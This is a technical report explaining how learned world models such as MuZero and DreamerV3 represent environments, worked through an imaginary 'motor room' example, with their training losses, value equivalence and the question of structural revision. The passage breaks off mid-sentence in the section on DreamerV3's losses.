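# Learned world models such as MuZero and DreamerV3: what they represent and whether they can revise their own structure

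## What is a learned world model, and what would it take to revise one?

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. An agent is any program that chooses actions, such as one that plays a board game or steers a robot arm. It can use the model's predictions to test a move before making it, or to practise for many thousands of steps without acting in the real environment. MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, uses its model to plan moves in chess, Go and Atari video games. DreamerV3 learns its behaviour from experience simulated by its model, and it was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations, as Murphy recounts in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

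Each of these models learns a particular way of summarising its environment during training. Determining what the summary contains is easier than determining whether a system could detect that its summary is persistently wrong and replace it with a better one.

People use the term "world model" for many other things, and Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes how little they agree on the details. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, narrows the term with three conditions. The model must keep an internal state that goes beyond the current observation, the state must change over time in a way that predicts what comes next, and it must reflect the consequences of actions. A program that turns a sentence into a plausible video clip doesn't meet the third condition. This report covers action-conditioned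 models that agents use and, like *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), leaves out video generators in general. A model's architecture doesn't determine whether it counts. Murphy describes DreamerV4, the successor to DreamerV3, as a video diffusion model, but it counts because it is conditioned on keyboard and mouse actions and an agent learns to act inside it.

The idea of a world model predates AI. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives and pick the best. Early AI researchers built such models by hand, but by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that "the world is its own best model". In 1990 Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* presented Dyna, a program that learned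 its model by recording what each action had led to in each place, then practised on that record between real steps. With 100 imagined steps for every real one, it generally found the shortest route through a small maze by its fourth trip. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, credit David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with reviving the idea for deep learning in 2018, when they showed that an agent could train entirely inside a simulation that neural networks had learned. MuZero then predicted only the quantities needed for planning instead of simulating everything. From 2020 on, the Dreamer series trained behaviour on imagined sequences across a widening range of tasks.

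### The motor room

A small imaginary environment illustrates the basic terms. An agent enters a room where a motor, hidden behind the wall, runs with probability 0.5 on each visit. When the motor runs, a lamp is lit and a door at the far end is open. Otherwise, the lamp is dark and the door is shut. The agent can see the lamp from the entrance but must walk up to the door to see whether it is open. The walls are red or blue with equal probability, and their colour affects nothing. The agent receives a reward of 1 for going through the open door and no reward for anything else. It can also light the lamp by hand, but this does not move the door.

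What the agent receives at each step is an observation, in this case a picture of part of the room. What it does is an action, and the score that comes back is the reward. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. The value of a situation is the sum of rewards the agent can expect from there on if it follows its policy. Most systems shrink later rewards a little, so that the value at time $t$ is

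$$V_\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ the reward at time $t$, and $\gamma$ a number just below 1. Murphy gives the arithmetic for $\gamma = 0.99$: a reward of 1 at the end of 15 steps counts for 0.86, and at the end of 17 steps for 0.84, so the agent has a reason to take the shorter way. If one ignores the shrinking, an agent that always walks to the door has a value of 0.5 on entering the motor room, before it has looked at anything.

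The agent cannot see the motor, so it cannot determine its situation from a single picture. Ideally, it would keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible hidden situation given everything the agent has observed and done so far. The belief state for the motor room is short enough to write out.

| What has happened on this visit | Probability that the door is open |
|---|---|
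| Nothing yet | 0.5 |
| The agent found the lamp lit | 1 |
| The agent found the lamp dark | 0 |
| The agent switched the lamp on before looking at it | 0.5 |
| The agent found the lamp dark, then lit it by hand | 0 |

Three of these histories end with the same picture, a lit lamp, but each has a different probability. An agent that uses only the current picture cannot tell them apart. It needs some record of its past actions.

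An agent can still do fairly well in this room without a model. A model-free method adjusts the policy or the values by trial and error, and after enough visits it would attach a high value to a lit lamp without representing anything about motors. A model-based method learns to predict the room and uses those predictions to choose actions. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) define a model as reversible access to the environment's dynamics, meaning that the agent can return to the same starting point and query what would have followed from a different action, which real environments don't allow. The usual argument for using a model is that it reduces the number of real interactions needed to find a good policy, which can be very large for model-free methods.

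Good performance is weak evidence of a coherent world model. Quanta Magazine describes a language model, trained by researchers at Harvard and MIT, that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan but had no consistent internal street map. Its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets.

MuZero and DreamerV3 both make predictions in a compressed form. An encoder turns observations into a latent state $z_t$, a vector of numbers that summarises the present situation, and a dynamics model predicts the next latent state $z_{t+1}$ from $z_t$ and the action $a_t$. Repeatedly feeding the dynamics model its own output, with no new observations, produces a rollout. MuZero computes rollouts when choosing an action, to search among possible moves. DreamerV3 computes them separately from acting, to train its policy. Neither design reserves a number in $z_t$ for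 the lamp or the motor, so researchers have to find out whether training puts one there.

### Two senses of "causal"

Over many visits, the door is open whenever the agent finds the lamp lit. If the agent instead switches the lamp on at every visit before looking, the door is open half the time, exactly as often as before. A causal model of the room correctly predicts both what goes together when nobody interferes and what happens when someone sets a variable from outside.

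Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use "causal" in a different sense, to mean that an internal representation affects the network's own output. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) calls an internal model "causally complete" if its value fully determines the output, so that the effect of editing the representation is predictable. The test involves editing because a quantity can be readable from the network without affecting its output. A probe, which is a small predictor trained to read a known quantity from a network's latent state, might recover the lamp perfectly from numbers that nothing downstream depends on. For world models, *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) also requires an edit to change the whole subsequent rollout as intended, not just the next readout.

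A model can easily be causal in one sense but not the other. A network trained only on visits in which nobody touched the lamp could predict the door from its internal number for the lamp without making a mistake on those visits. Raising that number by hand would make the network predict an open door, so the number is causal inside the network. But the network would be wrong about the room, because the lamp does not move the door. Conversely, a latent state might carry accurate information about the motor that the network does not use to predict the door.

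*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) contrasts the two usages, one referring to units within a network that a researcher can intervene on and the other to the real factors that generate the observations. An editing experiment on the network gives evidence about the units but, taken alone, very little about the real factors. Accurate predictions don't show that the two match either. Kim restates a standard result from causal inference that a model trained only to predict observed transitions can learn correlations without learning how the environment would evolve under other actions, unless it also has interventions or further assumptions. It is clearer to keep "causal model" for a correct account of the environment, and to say of a representation inside a network only that the network uses it.

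### Where a system keeps what it has learned

A network's weights are the numbers set by training. Its activations, which include the latent state, are the numbers it computes afresh as observations come in. A system may also have an external memory, separate from both, that it can read and write, such as a log, a table or a program. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) surveys agents built on language models and divides their memory in the same way, into parametric, latent and token-level forms. This division also fits world models fairly well.

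In the motor room, the weights would store the general pattern that the door tends to be open when the lamp is lit. The activations would store what has happened on the current visit, such as that the lamp was dark until the agent lit it. An external log would record that on visit 12 the agent lit the lamp and found the door shut.

The three stores differ in how fast they change and how long they last. Weights change slowly, over many training steps, and persist. Activations change at every step, but systems typically reset them when an episode ends. External memory can change at once and also persist, and people can inspect it. It can also hold the model. Murphy describes code world models, in which the rule for what happens next is a program in a language such as Python, often written by a language model. Editing a line of the program changes the rule without changing any weights. Moerland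 and colleagues point out that a replay buffer, the store of past transitions from which many agents train, is already a kind of transition model.

A system with fixed weights may therefore still change in its activations and in any external memory. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) defines latent memory as experience that a system retains in activation space while its parameters stay fixed.

### Three grades of change

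The smallest change is to update the state estimate. When the agent enters and finds the lamp lit, its probability that the door is open rises from 0.5 to 1. This is ordinary use of the model of the room and does not change it.

Suppose next that the agent moves to a building where the motors run on nine visits out of ten. A model that treats the running rate as an unknown number can infer it. If every rate is equally likely at the outset, the estimate starts at 0.5 and rises to $(1+9)/(2+10) \approx 0.83$ after ten visits, nine of them with the motors running. The model is inferring a parameter it already allows for, where "parameter" means a quantity in the environment and not a weight in the network. Formally, an unknown constant is one more hidden variable, as Murphy points out for contextual decision problems, where a fixed hidden setting governs each episode. A network can therefore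 in principle track such a setting in its activations while its weights stay fixed, provided that training has taught it to and that the activations persist from one visit to the next.

Suppose an electrician now rewires the room so that the door opens when the walls are red, whatever the motor does. A model whose only adjustable number is the motor's rate cannot express this rule. When the lamp is lit, the door is now open only half the time, and no setting of the rate accounts for that. The model lacks a dependency of the door on the wall colour. If its encoder has been discarding the wall colour as irrelevant, the model has to recover the colour before it can represent the new rule. Other rewirings would require a new variable, such as a second hidden switch. Structural revision means changing which variables or rules the model uses. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) similarly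 describes structure learning as learning "the variables and their functional dependencies".

An environment can change a lot without requiring structural revision of the model. Sutton tested three versions of Dyna on mazes that he altered partway through. In one maze, he blocked the short route after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. Two versions found the detour after about 800 more steps, and the third earned almost no further reward. In another maze, he opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps and left the old route intact. Only the version with a bonus for actions it had not tried in a long time found the shortcut. The list of places and moves stayed the same in both mazes, and the program just overwrote entries in its table. But the second maze shows a problem that applies to any kind of revision. The old route still worked exactly as predicted, so an agent that revised its model only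 when its predictions failed would never learn that the model was out of date.

Some formal work separates states, parameters and structure, mostly in active inference, a Bayesian theory of perception and action. In *Supervised structure learning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2023) let a model grow as data arrive. At each step they compare the current model with versions that have an extra state, an extra pattern of transitions, or a new factor (a separate kind of hidden variable), and they keep whichever is most probable given the new observations and a prior over models. Their "parameters" are the probabilities inside the model, so their terms match the grades above closely but not exactly. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) have an agent choose the actions that best discriminate between rival structures. They call this a partial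 solution because the agent starts with a learned model of a game and a set of hypotheses about its missing rule.

Whether choosing from such a set counts as structural revision depends partly on what the model allowed for beforehand, however drastic the change looks from outside. If a designer has supplied both "the door follows the motor" and "the door follows the walls", the choice between them is one more unknown parameter, and the model can handle the electrician's visit by re-estimating it. Similarly, a network trained on thousands of rooms with different wiring may appear to restructure its model when it is really inferring the value of a variable it learned to represent during training. Anyone who claims that a system with fixed weights has revised its structure needs to rule that out and show where in the activations or the external memory the new structure is.

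## How does MuZero's model work, and what does its training make it keep?

MuZero builds on AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and shogi by searching through possible continuations. AlphaZero's search used a simulator of each game to work out the position after a move, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, whose search uses a learned model instead of the simulator. MuZero still receives the list of legal moves for the current position, but deeper in the search it can consider illegal moves and continue past the end of a game. This works because the network soon learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games, and because training treats a finished game as a state that never changes.

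### One decision, step by step

The model consists of three functions, all of them neural networks:

$$z^0 = h(o_{\le t}, a_{<t}), \qquad (\hat r^k, z^{k+1}) = g(z^k, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(z^k)$$

The representation function $h$ is the encoder, which reads recent actions as well as observations. The dynamics function $g$ is the dynamics model, which here predicts the reward along with the next latent state. The prediction function $f$ takes a latent state and returns a value $v$ and a policy $p$, which gives a probability for each action. The index $k$ counts imagined steps, so $z^2$ is the latent state after two imagined actions.

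Suppose the agent stands at the entrance of the motor room and sees a lit lamp. The encoder turns the picture into $z^0$, and $f$ should assign $z^0$ a value near 1. Given $z^0$ and "walk to the door", $g$ should predict a reward of 0 and a new latent state $z^1$. Given $z^1$ and "go through", $g$ should predict a reward of 1.

For Atari games, $h$ receives the last 32 frames and actions and returns a 6 by 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell, 9,216 in total. DeepMind included the actions because an action in Atari, unlike a move in Go, does not always change the picture. An agent that found the lamp dark and then lit it by hand could therefore still tell that the door is shut, as long as those frames are among the last 32. At each real step, $h$ computes a new latent state from the latest 32 frames and actions, without using earlier latent states, so MuZero has no other memory of the episode.

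MuZero chooses its action by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that grows a tree of possible futures and spends most of its effort on the promising branches. The root of the tree is $z^0$. Each round of the search, called a simulation, goes as follows:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the search picks one action after another by the formula below, until it arrives at an action it has not yet tried.
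2. **Expansion.** It calls $g$ once to get the reward and latent state for that action, then calls $f$ once to get a policy and value for the new state, which joins the tree.
3. **Backup.** It adds up the predicted rewards along the path and the value at its end, discounting each by its distance, and updates the averages for every action on the path.

The selection formula is

$$a = \arg\max_a \left[ Q(z,a) + P(z,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}\left(c_1 + \log\frac{\sum_b N(z,b)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right)\right]$$

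$Q(z,a)$ is the average return of the simulations that took action $a$ from state $z$. MuZero rescales it to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the tree so far, because Atari scores have no fixed ceiling. $P(z,a)$ is the probability $f$ assigned to the action, and $N(z,a)$ is the number of times the search has taken it. The sum over $b$ counts visits to all the actions from that state. The fraction shrinks as the search takes an action more often. The constants are $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19{,}652$, so even after 800 visits the logarithm adds only about 0.04 to $c_1$.

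Suppose after ten simulations "walk to the door" has eight visits, a $Q$ of 0.9 and a $P$ of 0.6, while "light the lamp" has two visits, a $Q$ of 0.7 and a $P$ of 0.4. Walking scores $0.9 + 0.26 = 1.16$ and lighting the lamp scores $0.7 + 0.53 = 1.23$. The search tries the lamp next, although its $Q$ is lower so far.

After 800 simulations in the board games or 50 in Atari, MuZero samples a real action, with probabilities based on how often the search took each one from the root. The method has changed little since. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) uses the same formula. *TransZero* (2025) uses transformers, the networks behind language models, to expand the tree in parallel instead of one node at a time.

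### What the training loss compares

MuZero stores its games in a replay buffer. For training, it draws a stretch of a stored game, encodes the observations up to time $t$, and then runs $g$ for $K$ steps on the actions that the agent really took. With $r_t$ as the reward that follows action $a_t$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \ell^r(r_{t+k}, \hat r^k) + \sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\ell^v(G_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\right] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

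Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, and the last term discourages large ones. Schrittwieser and colleagues used $K = 5$ throughout. They trained $h$, $g$ and $f$ together, so an error in the value predicted five steps ahead also changes how $h$ encodes the first picture.

The reward target $r_{t+k}$ is simply the reward the agent received. The policy target $\pi_{t+k}$ is the share of visits that each action got when MuZero searched at that step. The search usually improves on the raw output of $f$, so training $f$ to match it makes the next search better. The value target in Atari combines ten real rewards with the search's own estimate $\nu$ of what comes after them:

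$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}, \qquad n = 10$$

In board games, the value target is the final result. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) emphasises that the search guides the model's learning as well as the choice of actions.

Training targets from an old game become outdated because a weaker network produced them. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze repeats the search on stored positions with the latest weights. It uses the resulting policies as targets in 80% of its updates and takes the estimate at the end of $G_t$ from a recent copy of the network. The observations, actions and rewards stay the same, so Reanalyze gets more training from the same experience.

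The loss has no term for the next observation, and no term that compares $z^k$, the latent state that $g$ predicted, with the latent state that $h$ would produce from the real observation at time $t+k$. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) describes the loss as a comparison between simulated and real steps, but the comparison covers only rewards, values and policies. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the latent state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it".

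In *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a consequence of this freedom in a setting simple enough for proofs: linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a cost that is quadratic in the state. A cost such as $x^2 + y^2$ does not change when the latent coordinates rotate. The encoder might therefore represent a situation as $(3, 4)$ while the dynamics model predicts $(5, 0)$, and both give the correct cost of 25. Tian and colleagues call this coordinate misalignment. Their algorithm predicts one step and then fits a matrix to align the two sets of coordinates. MuZero avoids the problem by predicting several steps, since applying $g$ again to the wrong coordinates would usually give a wrong cost. But predicting several steps only constrains features that affect the predicted quantities.

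Tian and colleagues prove that their MuZero-like method finds a nearly optimal controller by learning from costs alone, with an excess cost that shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ for $T$ steps of data. Among other things, they assume that the costs over several steps are enough to determine the whole state. The motor room breaks that assumption because no reward depends on the colour of the walls.

The original results supported this kind of training. MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero at Go without having the rules, and its median score over 57 Atari games was 2,041% of the human testers' level. It beat R2D2, the best earlier program, in 42 of those games. Reanalyze reached a median of 731% with about a hundredth of the experience. MuZero also failed at some games, scoring 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human testers averaged 4,753. In Go, its search matched AlphaZero's even with 100 times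 the thinking time it had in training. In Atari, the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attributed to a less accurate model.

### Value equivalence

The theory of what such a model has to get right came slightly later. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the Bellman operator, the basic update of value-based planning:

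$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,A) + \gamma v(S')\right]$$

It takes a guess $v$ at the value of every state and returns a revised guess, namely the reward for one step under policy $\pi$ plus the discounted guess for the state $S'$ in which that step ends. A model has its own version, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$, which uses the model's rewards and transitions. Choose some policies, collected in a set $\Pi$, and some such guesses, collected in a set $\mathcal{V}$. For that choice, the model is value equivalent to the environment if

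$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

Which models meet the definition depends on the sets of policies and functions. If the sets are small, many models qualify, including some that are wrong about most of the environment. Larger sets leave fewer models, and with all policies and all functions only a perfect model remains. Grimm and colleagues bound how quickly the possibilities shrink. For an environment with 4 states and 2 actions, the transition probabilities have 24 degrees of freedom. Two independent policies and two independent functions reduce that to at most 16, and the same two policies with four independent functions leave none.

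The practical argument for value equivalence is that a small model can't represent everything, and one trained to maximise the likelihood of the observed transitions may use its capacity on details that don't affect value. Grimm and colleagues limited the capacity of models in small test problems and found that models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than maximum-likelihood models of the same size.

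Requiring correct updates for arbitrary functions is still more than planning needs. In *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), the condition applies only to the policies' actual values. A model is properly value equivalent for $\Pi$ if

$$\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi$$

where $\tilde v_\pi$ is the value of the policy $\pi$ inside the model. Many different models can meet this condition even when $\Pi$ contains every possible policy, and a policy that is optimal in any one of them is also optimal in the environment. It is enough for $\Pi$ to contain all the deterministic policies, those that always take the same action in the same state. One model that met the condition for a maze of four rooms allowed diagonal moves, which the real maze does not. Its errors cancelled out in the values.

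Grimm and colleagues then connect this to MuZero. They simplify its loss to squared errors in reward and value, leave out the policy term, and take the search's value estimate to be the same as the network's. They also assume that the network's value errors are not concentrated in a few rare states. Under these conditions

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}^{\text{simplified}}\right] \;\ge\; \left(\text{proper value-equivalence loss for } \pi\right)^2$$

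for some constant $C > 0$, where $\pi$ is the policy that generated the data. Reducing MuZero's loss therefore lowers a ceiling on the model's value error.

This guarantee covers only the policy MuZero was following, but the optimality result needs it to hold for all deterministic policies. Search is useful because it considers actions the current policy would not take, so this difference matters. In a random environment, the ceiling also cannot fall to zero, even with a perfect model, because single outcomes vary around their average. Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow the gap between one policy and all of them by also training the model on the values of stored past policies, which slightly improved results on Atari. The later evidence on accuracy includes measurements of how far trained models fall short of value equivalence.

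### Four states become two

Once the agent has looked at the lamp without touching it, the motor room has four possible states, because the motor can be on or off and the walls can be red or blue. The table gives each state's undiscounted value for an agent that goes through the door whenever it is open. In the last column, the reward has changed so that going through the open door is rewarded only if the walls are red.

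| Motor | Walls | Value with the original reward | Value if the door pays only with red walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Red | 1 | 1 |
| On | Blue | 1 | 0 |
| Off | Red | 0 | 0 |
| Off | Blue | 0 | 0 |

With the original reward, the first two rows are identical, and so are the last two. An encoder can therefore give both "on" states one vector and both "off" states another. The resulting two-state model is properly value equivalent for every policy that ignores the walls, and one of those policies is optimal. Grimm and colleagues prove a general version of this in the 2021 paper: if some part of the state never affects the values of the policies in $\Pi$, a properly value-equivalent model may assign that part any dynamics. The restriction to policies that ignore the walls matters because a policy of walking only when the walls are red would have different values in the first two rows. But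 MuZero's policy is a function of the latent state, so once the encoder has dropped the colour, the policy cannot depend on it.

If the reward changes so that the two "on" states have values of 1 and 0, $f$ and $g$ still receive the same vector for both states, so each function can only return one answer for both. The best single answer under squared error is 0.5, which is wrong for both. The encoder has to change, because retraining $f$ or the reward output of $g$ can't recover a distinction that is missing from their input.

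The error can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose the agent can leave at once for a reward of 0.6. It should stay only when the motor is on and the walls are red. But the merged model never predicts more than 0.5 for staying, so the agent always leaves. It misses out on 0.4 of reward on a quarter of its visits, or 0.1 per visit on average. The electrician's rewiring makes the door follow the wall colour, which causes the same problem through the dynamics instead of the reward.

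MuZero's training allows this merging but doesn't require it. Apart from the mild penalty on large weights, nothing in the loss discourages the network from keeping the colour, and the latent state's 9,216 numbers leave plenty of room for it. Later work has decoded the latent states of trained networks to check what information they keep.

### When the next state is uncertain

MuZero's $g$ is deterministic, so it returns one next latent state for each action, even when the real outcome is random. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove that, under continuity conditions, a deterministic latent model can still predict a next state whose value is exactly the average value of the possible outcomes. Their proof covers a single step.

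When the search looks several steps ahead, its tree can leave out a plan that depends on what the agent will see. Suppose the agent plans from outside the motor room, and walking to the door now reduces the reward by 0.2. The best plan is to enter, look at the lamp and walk only if it is lit, which earns 0.8 half the time, or 0.4 on average. The model can assign this value of 0.4 to a single latent state for "has just entered". But if the search continues from that state, it has to choose the same action whether the lamp is lit or dark. If the training data contain as many walks with the lamp dark as with it lit, the search values walking at $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$ and turning back at 0.

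MuZero's loss is poorly suited to the obvious remedy, a $g$ that samples its next state. Voelcker and colleagues show that the expected loss then contains an extra term, the variance of the model's value predictions. In the original room, a correct random model predicts a value of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Its average squared error against an equally random real outcome is 0.5. A model that always predicts 0.5 has an error of only 0.25, so training favours it over the correct model. *λ-models* (2023) had already shown that learning the model and the values jointly, as MuZero does, gives biased results in random environments even if the network could represent the correct model.

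Voelcker and colleagues estimate the variance from several samples and subtract it. With this correction, a MuZero-style agent did better on simulated humanoid robots, but the effect was smaller on simulated dogs. They still recommend a separate, standard loss for learning the value of each individual state.

### Additions that change what the model keeps

Most later versions of MuZero add a loss that ties the latent state to the observations. The best-known example is EfficientZero, which Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*. They argue that reward, value and policy carry too little information to train a model from little data. A reward is a single number and often zero, and the value and policy targets are noisy early in training. The target EfficientZero adds, the encoded next observation, has at least a few hundred numbers.

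EfficientZero therefore adds a consistency loss. It runs $g$ forward to get a predicted latent state $\hat z_{t+k}$, encodes the real observation at that time to get $z_{t+k}$, and pulls the prediction towards the encoding:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = -\cos\left(q(p(\hat z_{t+k})),\ \mathrm{sg}[p(z_{t+k})]\right), \qquad k = 1,\dots,5$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are small extra networks, the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and $\mathrm{sg}$ ("stop gradient") means that training treats the encoding as a fixed target. This consistency loss adds the comparison that the original loss lacked. Together with two other changes, it brought EfficientZero to a median of 109% of human performance across the games in the Atari 100k benchmark after two hours of play in each. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) keeps the consistency loss and extends the search to continuous actions,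 such as the forces on a robot's joints.

The consistency loss trains $g$ to match the encodings $h$ produces, but it does not require $h$ to keep any particular information. If the encoder drops the wall colour, the colour is missing from both the prediction and its target, so the two can still match perfectly. The loss can also conflict with value equivalence. Voelcker and colleagues point out that a deterministic $g$ trained with a squared-error version of the loss learns to predict the average of the possible next encodings. Suppose a door is equally likely to be open, encoded as $+1$ with value 1, or shut, encoded as $-1$ with value 0. The average encoding is 0, and its value should be 0.5. A linear value function that is correct for both door states gives 0.5 there, but one that switches sharply from 0 to 1 near the middle may not.

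A decoder constrains the latent state more strongly. It is an extra network that reconstructs the observation from the latent state, with a loss on the difference. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) describes a MuZero that uses both a decoder and the consistency loss. In the motor room, a latent state that has to reproduce the picture must include the wall colour, because walls fill most of it. The lamp is more likely to be lost, because it covers only a few pixels and leaving it out barely raises the average error. Anand, Walker and colleagues dealt with this kind of problem in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) by adding a penalty on the worst-reconstructed pixel.

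Keeping more information has had mixed effects on performance. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that adding a reconstruction loss left MuZero's performance relatively unchanged, though MuZero usually began improving sooner. Anand and colleagues compared a decoder with two losses that use only latent states. Such additions improved MuZero's play on unseen levels of 16 video games, where the layout and appearance change but the goal stays largely the same. They helped less when a simulated robot arm trained on 45 tasks was given tasks with new reward functions. The robot-arm test is closer to the change of reward in the motor room. If the latent state still contains the wall colour, the agent can learn the new values, but it has to do so after the reward changes.

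*Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) changes the form of the latent state instead. Its model, COMET, replaces MuZero's single vector with a set of slots meant to hold separate objects, and searches over those slots. In the motor room, the lamp and the door might each have a slot. That would make it easier to see which objects the model represents, but a slot for the walls could still leave out their colour.

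## How does DreamerV3's model work, and what does its training make it keep?

MuZero's loss lets the encoder drop the wall colour, and one remedy researchers have added is a decoder. DreamerV3 was designed with one. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes three networks that learn at the same time: the world model, a critic that estimates the value of each predicted outcome, and an actor, which is the policy.

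### The recurrent state-space model

The world model is a recurrent state-space model, or RSSM. Its latent state at time $t$ is a pair, $s_t = (h_t, z_t)$. The recurrent state $h_t$ is a vector that serves as memory (in MuZero, $h$ was the encoder function). The other part, $z_t$, is random and describes the current observation $x_t$. At each step the model computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
h_t &= f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) && \text{(recurrent state)}\\
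\hat z_t &\sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t) && \text{(prior)}\\
z_t &\sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) && \text{(posterior)}\\
\hat x_t,\ \hat r_t,\ \hat c_t &\sim p(\,\cdot \mid h_t, z_t) && \text{(decoders)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The function $f$ updates the memory $h_t$ before the picture $x_t$ arrives. The prior then predicts $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone, while the posterior, which is the encoder, also uses $x_t$. Separate decoders use $h_t$ and $z_t$ to predict the picture, the reward, and a flag $c_t$ that is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends.

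$z_t$ consists of several variables, each of which takes one of a fixed set of codes. In the default model of 200 million parameters, each variable has 64 possible codes and $h_t$ consists of 8,192 numbers, according to the first version of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023).

Suppose that one of these variables records whether the lamp in the motor room is lit. When the agent enters, the prior should give "lit" a probability of 0.5. The posterior also takes the image as input, so it identifies whether the lamp is lit. If the lamp is lit and the agent walks to the door, both facts enter the next $h$, and a well-trained prior would predict an open door. If the agent lights the lamp by hand before looking, that action enters $h$ too, so the prior can predict a lit lamp and still give the door 0.5. The RSSM can therefore, in principle, keep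 the belief state needed for this room. MuZero recomputes its latent state from the last 32 frames, but DreamerV3 carries $h_t$ forward, so information about who lit the lamp need not be lost after a fixed number of steps.

### What each loss forces into the latent state

The world model's loss has three terms, summed over time steps:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L} &= \textstyle\sum_t \left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}\right)\\
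\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} &= -\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} &= \max\left(1,\ \mathrm{KL}\left[\mathrm{sg}(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t))\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\right]\right)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} &= \max\left(1,\ \mathrm{KL}\left[q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p(z_t \mid h_t))\right]\right)
\end{aligned}
$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior is from the prior. One can read it as how much information $z_t$ takes from the picture beyond what the model had already predicted, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). As in EfficientZero's consistency loss, $\mathrm{sg}$ marks the side that training treats as fixed.

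The prediction loss makes the latent state hold enough information to reconstruct the picture and to predict the reward and the end of the episode. The dynamics loss moves the prior towards the posterior, which also trains $h_t$ to keep whatever helps predict the next picture. The representation loss, at a tenth of the strength, trains the encoder instead, so that it records less of what the prior can't predict.

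These last two terms can penalise a lasting feature only when it is first recorded, but they penalise recording noise at every step. The wall is equally likely to be either of two colours when the agent enters, so recording its colour adds a penalty of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats at that step. From then on, $h_t$ can carry the colour and the prior can predict it, with no further penalty. Recording a randomly flickering screen would add a penalty at every step.

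The "max" in both terms is called free bits. While the divergence is below 1 nat, the term is constant and has no effect on training. Hafner and colleagues added it to rule out a degenerate solution in which $z_t$ is easy to predict because it contains nothing about the picture. In the motor room, the encoder can record either the lamp or the colour on entry without raising either term. Recording both takes 1.39 nats, which raises the representation loss by a tenth of the excess, about 0.04. This is much smaller than the error from reconstructing all the walls in the wrong colour.

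Free bits can also keep the dynamics loss from training the prior. Suppose the agent has seen the lamp and walks to the door, and the door's state is the only thing it has left to find out. A prior that ignores the lamp gives a probability of 0.5 that the door is open, so the divergence is 0.69 nats whether the door turns out to be open or closed. That is below the 1-nat threshold, so the loss doesn't train the prior to use the lamp. In a room with more to predict, other surprises at the same step would raise the total above 1 nat, and the loss would then train the door prediction too.

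When observations are lists of numbers instead of pictures, the size of the numbers matters too. DreamerV3 passes them through a function called symlog:

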